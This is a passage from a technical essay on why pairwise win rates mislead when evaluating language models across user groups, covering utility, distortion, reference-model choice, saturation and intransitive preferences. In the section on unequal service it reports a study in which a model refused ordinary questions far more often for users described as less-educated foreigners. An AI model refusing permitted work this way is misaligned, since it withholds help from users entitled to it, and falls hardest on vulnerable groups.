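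For the same reason, you can't work out a group's average utility from its win rate. A group in which every member gained 0.006 would also have a win rate of 53 percent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work on combining people's preferences. Unless the curve is a straight line, two populations can have the same win rate but different average utility. For example, a group whose members don't care which answer they get would have a win rate of 50 percent, and so would a group split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences.

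How far the win rate diverges from the average gain depends on how consistently people choose. In the next table, the gains and losses are the same as in the example, and only $\beta$ changes.

| Choice sensitivity | Wins among the 60 who gain | Wins among the 40 who lose | Group win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 31% | 44% |
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
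| no randomness | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The average gain is −0.26 in every row. The win rate is below 50 percent, consistent with that loss, until $\beta$ reaches about 16, and then it rises above 50 percent. More careful judges can therefore make the win rate a worse guide to the average, because they choose more consistently, and it is inconsistency that distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones.

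A sensitivity of 20 is high. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suggest about 4.6 as an illustration, at which a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best 1 percent of the time. The reversal can still happen at that value, though it takes a more lopsided group. If 75 people gain 0.2 and 25 lose 0.9, the win rate is 54 percent, but the group loses 0.075 per person on average.

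*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if people's gains are spread symmetrically around the average, the win rate is above 50 percent exactly when the average gain is positive. Economists' standard models of varied tastes, which use the bell curve, meet this condition. The example does not, because sixty people are slightly above the average and forty are well below it. This kind of asymmetry is a particular concern for fairness researchers, because they are trying to detect minorities that lose heavily.

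Without symmetry, the damage has no upper limit if utilities are unbounded. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70 percent of users gain one unit from an option and 30 percent lose $M$ units. With $\beta=1$, the option wins at least 51 percent of comparisons however large $M$ is. They also show, for a simplified setting, that the usual way of fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody weights each user by the average of $p(1-p)$ over pairs of answers, where $p$ is the chance that the user picks a given answer in the pair. For a single pair, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a user who is torn between the answers and about 0.01 for one who is 99 percent sure.

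Their simulations give some idea of how often this matters. They modeled the simulated users on real people, without imposing symmetry, and the standard fit conflicted with the population's average preferences 12 percent of the time. Their own method, which follows the majority on each pair as closely as it can, conflicted with them 8 percent of the time. Part of that 8 percent is estimation error, so it is only a rough guide to how often majorities and averages conflict, though it suggests that reversals are uncommon but not rare.

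### The probability of superiority

Statisticians know the same problem from medical trials. The probability of superiority is the chance that a value drawn from one distribution is higher than one drawn from another, for example that a treated patient does better than an untreated one. *Probabilistic index* proposes this measure for comparing treatments and makes a reasonable case that it is easier to understand than the average improvement in standard deviations that researchers often report. A doctor may not know what to make of half a standard deviation.

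A win rate measures something different from the mean difference. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* that with bell-shaped outcomes, a measure based on wins depends on the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. If a treatment adds 5 points to the average, a randomly chosen treated patient has a 76 percent chance of doing better than a randomly chosen control patient when the standard deviation is 5, and a 57 percent chance when it is 20. The paper concludes that a measure based on wins can establish that a treatment works but is a poor guide to how much better it is.

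Readers are also tempted to take the probability of superiority for the share of patients who benefit. The statistician David Hand showed in 1992 that the two can point in opposite directions. Thomsen and colleagues illustrate this with three patients, for whom higher scores are better:

| Patient | Score without treatment | Score with treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
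| 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 |

A trial never observes both scores for the same patient, so it compares treated patients with other, untreated ones. The treated score is higher in three of the nine possible pairings of a treated score with an untreated score, so the probability of superiority is 33 percent, even though two of the three patients benefit. Even and Josse (2025) warn in *Rethinking the Win Ratio* that the measure can also favor a treatment that helps only a minority.

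In *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020) corrected a widely downloaded article that had made this mistake. In the article's example, people on a weight-loss drug ended a trial one pound lighter on average than people on a placebo, and a randomly chosen drug taker was heavier than a randomly chosen placebo taker 48.6 percent of the time. The article took this to mean that 48.6 percent of patients got worse. But the same result could have occurred if the drug took one pound off everybody, in which case no one got worse. Greenland and colleagues report that, for bell-shaped outcomes with equal spread, a probability of superiority anywhere between 17 and 83 percent can contradict the experience of most patients.

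Comparisons of language models avoid part of this problem because the same judge reads both answers. *Expectations of objective threats and aversive feelings in specific fears*, a psychological study that uses the measure, distinguishes this within-person version, the share of participants who score higher in one condition than in the other. For the three patients, it would be 67 percent, the true share who benefit. Their average change would still be −1, so even the paired measure doesn't show how large the gains and losses are.

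Unless people choose consistently, a win rate doesn't even show what share of the group benefits. In the earlier table, 60 percent of the group gains in every row, but the win rate is 60 percent only in the last row. If every member gained 0.02 and had a sensitivity of 20, the win rate would also be 60 percent, even though everyone would benefit. Hand's problem again applies in full when different users try different models and researchers compare their ratings afterward.

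### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure how much average utility comparisons can cost a population. In their model, each user $i$ has a utility $u_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every available answer $x$, and chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula with a common $\beta$. A method sees the comparisons and picks an answer, or a set of probabilities over answers. Its distortion is the worst case, over all possible populations, of this ratio:

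$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best answer}}{\text{average utility of the answer the method picks}}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best answer for the population. The term comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

When each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

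$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is close to $\beta/2$ unless $\beta$ is small. It is about 2.34 for a sensitivity of 4.6 and about 10 for a sensitivity of 20.

The proof uses a population in which a minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while the majority gets nothing from the special answer and a small utility from each of the others. One can then choose the size of the minority so that every answer beats every other answer exactly half the time. With $\beta=4.6$ and a small utility of 0.1, the minority has to make up about 19 percent of the population. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.187, and each of the others has 0.081. But because all the win rates are equal, the data can't show which answer is special, and a method that guesses among many answers will nearly always miss it.

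More users would not help. A million additional people, each judging one pair, would establish more precisely that the win rates are 50 percent, and they are 50 percent whichever answer is the special one. The larger sample reduces the error in estimating the win rate, and in this population the win rate contains nothing about which answer is best. (With only two answers, a guess is right half the time, so the expected loss is smaller.)

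Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody, as is common, does worse than the bound. With enough data, this method picks the answer with the highest average win rate against the others. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 for a sensitivity of 4.6. Gölz and colleagues apply the result to Chatbot Arena, where the top-ranked model could in principle be several times less useful on average than a model ranked below it. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that they occur on the site.

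If each user makes two or more comparisons, a method could in principle escape the bound by detecting that the people who choose the special answer in one comparison also choose it in the next. But the bound still applies to any method that never picks what voting theorists call a Condorcet loser, an option that loses a majority vote against every other option. After a small adjustment to the population, the special answer is a Condorcet loser, so a method that serves this population best must pick an answer that most people reject in every comparison.

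### Asking the same person again

If a person judged the same pair many times, the record would show how strong the preference was. Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeats a researcher needs in order to rank models by average utility. For each user and task, the researcher collects $d$ judgments of the same two models. The method rests on a way of writing the utility difference as an endless sum, where $p$ is the person's chance of choosing the new model:

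$$u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that the new model wins $k$ times in a row, which a researcher can estimate from $k$ repeats. With a single comparison, the researcher can estimate only the first term, $2p-1$, whose average over people is the win rate on a different scale. The later terms contain the information about strength that the win rate leaves out.

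One of their methods turns this into a scoring rule. A person who chooses the new model $w$ times out of $d$ contributes $(H_w-H_{d-w})/\beta$, where $H_w=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1w$ and $H_0=0$. Before dividing by $\beta$, a record of 5 to 3 contributes 0.45 and a record of 8 to 0 contributes 2.72, so lopsided records count much more than close ones. In the example of the sixty and the forty, the expected score is positive for up to seven repeats and falls barely below zero at eight. A researcher would need a very large number of people, or more repeats, to detect that it is negative.

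In general, the number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1 divided by the utility gap between the closest two models, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. A more obvious approach, which estimates each person's utilities within their permitted range and averages the estimates, needs a number of repeats proportional to 1 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples them. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. With $d$ repeats, a researcher can see only the first $d$ moments of how $p$ varies across users and tasks (its average, the average of its square, and so on). Two populations can match on all of these moments and still have average gains of opposite sign.

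Another of their methods needs only one or two answers from most people and many from a few. It draws the number of repeats at random for each user and task, and gives extra weight to the later terms because it seldom reaches them. In one set of simulations, the average was between 1 and 2.24 comparisons. The number of different users and tasks needed still grows quickly as the gap shrinks, roughly with the square of 1 over the gap.

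Existing data are a poor fit for these methods. The Chatbot Arena users in the dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite cast fewer than three votes each on average, usually on different prompts and models. The theory also requires repeated judgments to be independent. A person who remembers choosing the left-hand answer five minutes ago will probably choose it again, and eight identical choices would then look like a strong preference. Spacing the judgments out would reduce this problem, but some participants would drop out.

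Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding sources of information. Under certain assumptions about how tastes vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of tastes in a population. The time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, since people tend to decide faster when one answer is clearly better. Both methods depend on assumptions that a researcher would have to check separately in each group. For example, some groups may read more slowly, which could make their preferences look weaker than they are.

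### Groups whose members differ

Computing win rates by group reduces the problem only if the groups separate the people who gain from the people who lose. If the sixty and the forty in the example were separate groups, their win rates would be 88 percent and almost zero, and the harm would be easy to see. But researchers usually define groups by age, country or language. Suppose a new model gives shorter answers. Most older users slightly prefer them, but those with complicated illnesses lose details they depend on. The win rate for older users could well be 53 percent, which would hide that harm.

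This adds a condition to the claim that every group gains, which is the claim win rates support best. For one person judging one pair of answers, a win rate above 50 percent implies a gain. For a group, it implies an average gain only if the members' gains are similar or symmetrically spread, or if the win rate is high enough to rule out an average loss. How high depends on $\beta$. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the win rate without an average gain is highest when a large majority gains a little and a minority drops from 1 to 0. This maximum is about 62 percent for $\beta=4.6$ and about 83 percent for $\beta=20$. The win rates in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment ranged from 54.5 to 60 percent, so even if they were exact, they would fall below the lower of these thresholds.

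Win rates can be just as misleading in comparisons between groups. If everyone in a second group, also with a sensitivity of 20, loses 0.01, that group's win rate is 45 percent, compared with 53 percent for the original group. A developer guided by the worst-group win rate would therefore attend to the second group first, even though the original group's average loss is 26 times as large.

### The case for counting wins

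A win rate does measure the share of comparisons that went each way. These examples don't affect Zhang and Ranganath's proof that only win rates respect recorded preferences, because the proof takes the preference probability for each pair of answers as given. The proof also allows a version of the win rate that takes the log-odds of each probability before averaging. If each probability belonged to one person, that version would equal the average gain multiplied by $\beta$. But in most comparison data, each probability already pools many people, and taking log-odds afterward cannot recover the differences between them.

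Defenders of majority preference can also reject the comparison that makes the example look bad. Saying that each of the forty loses eight times as much as each of the sixty gains requires measuring different people's utilities on a common scale, and choices alone don't supply one. Counting each preference once, as elections do, avoids this problem. It also gives people no reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel, whereas weighting preferences by strength would.

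People can disagree about whether average utility is the right goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about equality will prefer the first answer. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether the average is the right goal, and Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

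Some researchers build majority preference into training through Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a model that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons. A voting method called maximal lotteries uses the same idea. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning exactly equals their lower bound, so with one comparison per user, no method offers a better worst-case guarantee of average utility. Even someone who cares only about average benefit therefore has a reason to pursue majority wins when data are this limited.

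Still, someone who believes in majority rule presumably cares about a majority of people, and a win rate counts comparisons. With a sensitivity of 5, the new model in the example would win 38 percent of comparisons in a group where 60 percent of the members are better off with it. Majority rule is also an awkward principle for fairness research. Researchers compute group win rates because a majority of all users can outvote a badly served minority, and 60 percent of a group can outvote the other 40 percent in the same way.

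## How the choice of reference model changes the gap between groups

The gap between two groups' win rates depends on the reference model, and a different reference could reverse it. This would be true even if none of the problems described so far existed, so that all members of a group got the same benefit from each answer, every group had a choice sensitivity of 1, and researchers knew how much each model was worth to each group on a common scale from 0 to 10.

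### A separate zero point for each group

Say the new model is worth 8.5 to group A and 5 to group B, and researchers can compare it with either of two reference models:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New model's level | 8.5 | 5 |
| First reference's level | 8 | 3 |
| Win rate against the first reference | 62% | 88% |
| Second reference's level | 6 | 5 |
| Win rate against the second reference | 92% | 50% |

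The new model gives the same answers in both cases, but it appears to favor group B by 26 points against the first reference and group A by 42 points against the second.

A win rate measures how far the new model is above or below the reference, so the reference's level is the zero point, and each group has its own. Group A's zero point is 8 in the first comparison and 6 in the second, while group B's is 3 and then 5. In log-odds, the gap between the two win rates is

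$$\log\frac{W_A}{1-W_A}-\log\frac{W_B}{1-W_B}=\beta\big[(L_A(M)-L_B(M))-(L_A(R)-L_B(R))\big]$$

The first bracket on the right is the new model's inequality, 3.5 in group A's favor. The second is the reference's inequality, 5 for the first reference and 1 for the second. Subtracting gives −1.5 and 2.5, so the sign changes.

A model may have a high win rate in a group only because the reference served that group badly. Equal win rates across groups mean only that the new model is exactly as unequal as the reference. For example, the new model wins 73 percent of comparisons in both groups against a reference worth 7.5 to group A and 4 to group B.

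The gap in win rates reflects the gap in how well the new model serves the two groups only if the reference model serves both equally well. Against a reference worth 4 to everyone, the new model would win 99 percent of comparisons in group A and 73 percent in group B. In the study of 13 demographic groups by Zhao and colleagues, the models matched the opinions of different income groups about equally well before adaptation, and likewise for marital status, so the differences between these groups after adaptation came from the adaptation.

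The reference can also change which model a developer chooses. Suppose a second candidate is worth 8 to group A and 6 to group B. Against the first reference, it wins 50 percent of comparisons in group A and 95 percent in group B, so its worst-group win rate is 50 percent, below the original candidate's 62 percent. Against the second reference, it wins 88 percent in group A and 73 percent in group B, so its worst-group win rate is 73 percent, above the original's 50 percent. A developer who used the first reference would pick the original, which gives the worse-served group less.

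Replacing the original candidate with the second one changes the log-odds of a win by −0.5 in group A and +1 in group B, whichever reference the researchers use. So if two models are compared against the same reference, the difference between their group gaps is safer to interpret than either gap alone.

### How unequally models serve groups now

This matters mainly because models don't serve all groups equally well. The best evidence comes from comparisons between languages. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back. A panel of three language models then scored how much of the meaning had survived, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.88 for German, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian.

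The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the log of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Maltese was an exception, scoring around 0.74 despite having very little web text, perhaps because the European Union translates so much into its official languages. Professional linguists also rated 300 of the round trips, and their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the panel's. Agreement was about as good for the least-resourced languages as for the others, since the judges only had to compare two English texts.

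Translation is a narrow skill, but a similar pattern appears in the open-ended answers that win-rate studies usually compare. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A language model scored the answers and might have been biased against some languages, so the researchers translated some Hindi answers into English and some English answers into Hindi. They found that the language of an answer did not affect its score.

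The choice of reference model changes the gap between groups because some models perform more unevenly across languages than others. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5 scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini-3-Flash on sequences of East Asian languages. On sequences of low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 79.4 and no other model exceeded 64.4. A new model would probably win about as often against GLM-5 as against Gemini-3-Flash among East Asian users, but much more often against GLM-5 among speakers of the low-resource languages.

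The gap between languages can vary widely even among models from a single company. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists the scores of five older Claude models on a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages. The strongest model scored 96.7 percent in Hindi and 78.9 percent in Yoruba, while the weakest scored 80.1 and 46.1 percent. Across the five models, the gap between the two languages ranged from 17.5 to 34 points.

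Differences also arise among people who all write in English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens studied this in *Lost in Translation* (not the paper on bias scores with the same title). They had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency, gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models, and had another language model score the answers out of 5. For most aspects of fluency, each step up a four-step scale raised the score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The effect is modest, and the machine-translated prompts may not resemble what learners of English write. The scores also correlated with human ratings at only 0.55.

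If less fluent prompts lower the quality of every model's answers by the same amount, win rates won't show the loss.

By contrast, an early study of education and nationality found a disadvantage that was much larger in one model than in others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. Claude Opus refused almost 11 percent of questions when the user was a foreigner with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2 percent in both cases.

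If a new model always answered, beat every refusal, and won half of the remaining comparisons, it would win about 55 percent of comparisons against Claude Opus for the less educated foreign users and 52 percent for the control. It would win 50 percent against GPT-4 for both groups. The apparent advantage for the first group would come entirely from Claude's refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect, and the models they tested are now more than two years old.

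Recent models are more equal on some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0 percent on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. With that average, only a few scores can be very low, though the same document states that output quality varies by language. *XLGoBench* (2026), which tests models on algorithmic problems, found scores near 100 percent in every language on the simplest problems. Gaps appeared at intermediate difficulty and were largest for Tamil and Telugu. GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English on one task. A reference model can therefore serve two groups equally well on easy prompts but very unequally on harder ones, so its zero points also depend on which prompts the researchers choose.

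### When the reference wins or loses too often

A reference that is far better or far worse than the new model creates another problem. Because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at the ends, a win rate close to 0 or 100 percent hardly moves when the model improves. This is called saturation, and it can affect one group much more than another. Suppose the new model in the example receives an update worth exactly one unit to each group:

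| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the first reference, before and after | 62% → 82% | 88% → 95% |
| Change | +20 points | +7 points |
| Win rate against the second reference, before and after | 92% → 97% | 50% → 73% |
| Change | +5 points | +23 points |

The update helps the groups equally, but it seems to help mainly group A when compared with the first reference model and mainly group B when compared with the second.

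Converting the win rates to log-odds removes this distortion in principle, since the change is then 1 in every case. But log-odds estimates are imprecise when the win rate is near 0 or 100 percent. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.2 at a win rate of 50 percent, 0.6 at 97 percent and 1 at 99 percent. If a model wins every comparison in a group, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

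In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of reference model affects model rankings, but they did not study groups of users. They collected answers from 22 models to the prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, which has 500 difficult questions about software, mathematics and logic, and 250 creative writing requests. Five language models served as judges, and each compared every pair of answers to every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

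They used these data to build one ranking from all the pairs and 22 others, each from only the comparisons with a single reference. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.957, and the worst was OpenAI's o3, with 0.818. Of the 231 pairs of models, using Gemma as the reference reversed about 5, and using o3 reversed about 21.

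The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst reference for all five judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted agreement against each reference's rank and found an inverted U, with agreement highest for mid-ranked references and lowest for those at either end. A smaller replication on another set of prompts, AlpacaEval, showed that a weak reference can be even worse than a strong one. The lowest agreement there was 0.600, with the old model Falcon 40B. Developers often choose a strong model as the standard to beat or a weak one as a baseline, and these results count against both choices.

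The choice of reference model affected agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking about as much as the choice of judge, or more. Replacing the best judge with the worst lowered the agreement by 0.18, even when the judges compared all the pairs. Replacing the best reference with the worst lowered it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

Saturation explains much of this. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts provided no evidence about which of the others was better. The paper calls a prompt informative for two models if they receive different verdicts against the reference, counting a clear win and a slight win as different. With o3 as the reference, 45.5 percent of the comparisons between models were informative. With Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, the figure was 50.9 percent. Even with o3 Mini, the most informative reference, it was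 only 61.1 percent.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a researcher needs to tell two models apart through a shared reference. The next table assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm:

| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts with the most informative reference | Total prompts with o3 as reference |
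|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard-v2.0 has too few prompts to detect the smallest difference reliably, whichever of the 22 reference models is used. With an average reference, this would take 1,143 prompts. A statistical test that accounts for how clearly each model won reduces the number to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

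A fairness study needs enough data in every group. The MaxMin-RLHF experiment compared two training methods by measuring each against the same base model on 50 prompts per group. That is enough to detect a split of about 75 to 25, but not one of 65 to 35. Showing that one group's win rate is 55 percent rather than 50 takes about 620 judgments without ties. By the same standard, showing that two groups' win rates differ by 5 points takes about 1,240 in each group.

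Some groups may also have more wasted comparisons than others. Suppose a reference is excellent in English and poor in Yoruba. Nearly every candidate model would lose to it in English, so the researchers would learn little about which candidate was best for English speakers, while the Yoruba win rates would show the differences between candidates clearly. Comparisons can be wasted even when a group's win rate is moderate. If the reference always wins on two thirds of a group's prompts and always loses on the rest, the candidate's win rate for that group is 33 percent, but small improvements to the candidate would not change it.

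### Several references, or one in the middle

The obvious remedy is to use several references. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding random references brought the ranking steadily closer to the one from all pairs. Avoiding a bad first reference mattered more, because a single random reference already had an average tau of 0.92.

Averaging over references replaces each group's zero point with an average zero point. In the main example, the average win rates against the two references are 77 percent for group A and 69 percent for group B. This gap is smaller than the gap against either reference alone, but it is no closer to measuring how well the new model serves each group. It compares the new model's inequality of 3.5 with the references' average inequality of 3, so a different pair of references would give a different gap.

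Adding more reference models would make the comparison more precise, but not fairer if they all have the same weakness. *M-GATE* averages its scores over 53 models, and Fijian still scored 0.29, so a large panel of current models would set a low baseline for Fijian speakers.

Reporting the results against each reference separately is more useful than averaging them. If group A's win rate is higher than group B's against every reference, the new model favors group A more than any of the references does. If the order of the groups changes from one reference to another, as in the example, readers can see that the gap says as much about the references as about the new model. (The order of the models themselves can also change with the reference if preferences run in a circle, which this example rules out.)

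Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs a full ranking choose a reference from the middle of the field. They found that a trial with ten prompts and at least three models was enough to identify the least informative references. Choosing a reference this way reduces saturation, but a model in the middle overall can still be among the best for one group and among the worst for another. Anthropic's published Claude scores contain a slight example of this. The third model in the list scored lower than the second in Hindi and Bengali, but higher in Swahili and Yoruba.

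Researchers could run the ten-prompt trial separately in each group and look for a reference that is informative in all of them. If no such model exists, giving each group its own mid-ranked reference would solve the saturation problem within each group, but the groups' win rates would then describe improvements over different models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a mediocre model is mediocre only relative to the models under test, so researchers have to keep choosing new references as models improve. If a developer changes its reference between annual reports, the gap between groups can grow or shrink even when the developer's own model stays the same. Using both the old and new references in one year's report would show how much of the change came from the switch.

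### The product people use now

A company that plans to replace its chatbot has a natural reference model in the version its customers already use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prefer this kind of reference where one exists, provided that researchers draw no conclusions about other pairs of models. Such a reference also makes the win rate easier to interpret because, under the assumptions of this example, a win rate above 50 percent in a group means that the replacement would make that group better off.

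Comparing a new model with the company's older one shows which groups gain from the change, but a company can earn a high win rate by fixing its own past neglect. In *M-GATE*, average translation scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over the period its models cover, while those for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. If preferences followed these scores, a typical newer model would beat a typical older one more often among speakers of low-resource languages, even though those speakers would still be much worse served, with an average score 0.34 lower. Burkert and colleagues note that high-resource languages improved less partly because they were already near the top of the scale, so saturation can affect direct scores as well as win rates. However, the best recent models reached about 0.74 in low-resource languages, which suggests that the inequality really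 is shrinking.

People in different groups may also use different products. Some pay for the strongest model, some use a free one, and some rely on a search engine or have nothing comparable. Comparing the new model with whatever each person currently uses would be a sensible way to estimate who would benefit from switching. But the group with the worst alternative would tend to have the highest win rate, and a reader who took the win rates as a ranking of how well the new model serves each group would get the order backward.

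### Reporting how well the reference serves each group

The remaining remedy is to measure the reference's level in each group and publish it next to the win rate. In the example, this fully resolves the apparent contradiction between the two comparisons. A win rate of 62 percent corresponds to a gain of 0.5 and one of 88 percent to a gain of 2, so the first reference gives levels of 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 for group A and 3 + 2 = 5 for group B. The second reference gives the same levels, 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 and 5 + 0 = 5.

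This calculation is harder in real studies because it requires each group's choice sensitivity and the reference model's level in the same units as the gains. For example, there is no known way to convert between a score of 78.9 percent on a knowledge test in Yoruba and a win rate of 60 percent among Yoruba speakers.

Even rough information about the reference model is useful. If a direct test shows that the reference serves group B worse than group A, and group B's win rate is no higher than group A's, then the new model also serves group B worse, as long as a given difference in quality affects both groups' choices equally. If group A's win rate is above 50 percent and group B's is below it, the conclusion holds even without that condition. But if the worse-served group has the higher win rate, as often happens when a developer improves a neglected language, the new model may have narrowed,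 eliminated or reversed the inequality. To tell which, researchers would need to know how large the initial inequality and the gains were.

Developers already publish some of the necessary figures. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic compared its accuracy in English with its accuracy in several low-resource languages. Scores for separate languages are more useful than an average over 42 languages, because each group needs its own baseline. For groups defined by age, education or income, a developer would have to collect new data, since people in those groups may want different things even when they write in the same language.

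The main reason to measure how well the reference serves each group, instead of measuring each new model directly and skipping the comparison, is cost. Careful direct measurement in many groups is expensive, and a developer may test dozens of versions of a model in a year. The developer could measure one fixed reference thoroughly and then use cheaper pairwise comparisons to estimate how far each new version has moved from it. Once new versions win so often that the comparisons saturate, the developer would have to measure a new reference.

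## When preferences between models run in a circle

A developer who compares every new model with one fixed reference has to infer how the new models would fare against each other. If model A usually beats the reference and model B usually loses to it, the developer would expect A to beat B. This inference can fail because preferences are sometimes intransitive, meaning that people prefer A to the reference, the reference to B, and B to A. When a group's preferences run in a circle like this, no set of levels can account for them, and whether a model looks better for that group can depend on which opponent the researchers chose.

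### Degrees of transitivity

Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of comparisons and B beats C in 70 percent. Researchers use several conditions for how often A should then beat C:

| Condition | A beats C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 77.8% |

The weak condition only requires A to beat C at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test for this condition. The moderate condition requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the smaller of the other two win rates, and the strong condition requires it to be at least as high as the larger.

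If A beats C only 45 percent of the time, the weak condition fails and the preferences form a full circle, which is called hard intransitivity. Soft intransitivity means that the third win rate differs from the one the other two imply. If A beats C 73 percent of the time instead of 77.8, the win rates are softly intransitive even though they meet the strong condition. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a test that covers both forms. The test converts the win rates to log-odds and adds them around the circle, from A to B to C and back to A. The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the win rates exactly only if the sum is zero for every circle.

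Soft intransitivity can arise without any inconsistent choices. Take three models whose utility depends on the type of prompt, with half the prompts of each type and $\beta=1$:

| Model | Utility on factual prompts | Utility on creative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

On each of the two types of prompt, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Averaged over both types, model A beats B in 50 percent of comparisons, and B beats C in 61 percent. If these averages also followed the formula, A would beat C in 61 percent of comparisons, but it does so in 73 percent.

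### Where circles come from

One person's choices can form a circle when the answers differ in several qualities. In an example adapted from *ELSPR* (2025), a reader ranks three answers on rigor, vividness and richness:

| Answer | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If the reader always picks the answer that is better on two of the three qualities, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

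The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated a related pattern in 1969. He offered people a series of gambles in which slightly larger prizes came with slightly smaller chances of winning. Some people chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles, because the chances looked nearly the same, but chose the gamble with the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series. Someone might likewise choose the friendlier of two chatbot answers when they seem about equally accurate, and notice the loss of accuracy only after several such steps. No utility numbers fit choices like these, so they cannot show which answer benefits the person most.

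*Beyond Arrow* (2026) suggests that conflicts between qualities are common. It treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and found at least one circle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects on a general-knowledge test. Because the search covered every set of three measures, the result shows that circles exist in most subjects, but not that a typical set of three models forms one.

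A group can also have circular preferences when all its members are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives the standard example with three voters:

| Voter's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
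| Majority | A | B | C |

Each model beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. No model beats every other, so there is no Condorcet winner. A larger sample of people with the same mix of rankings would produce the same circle.

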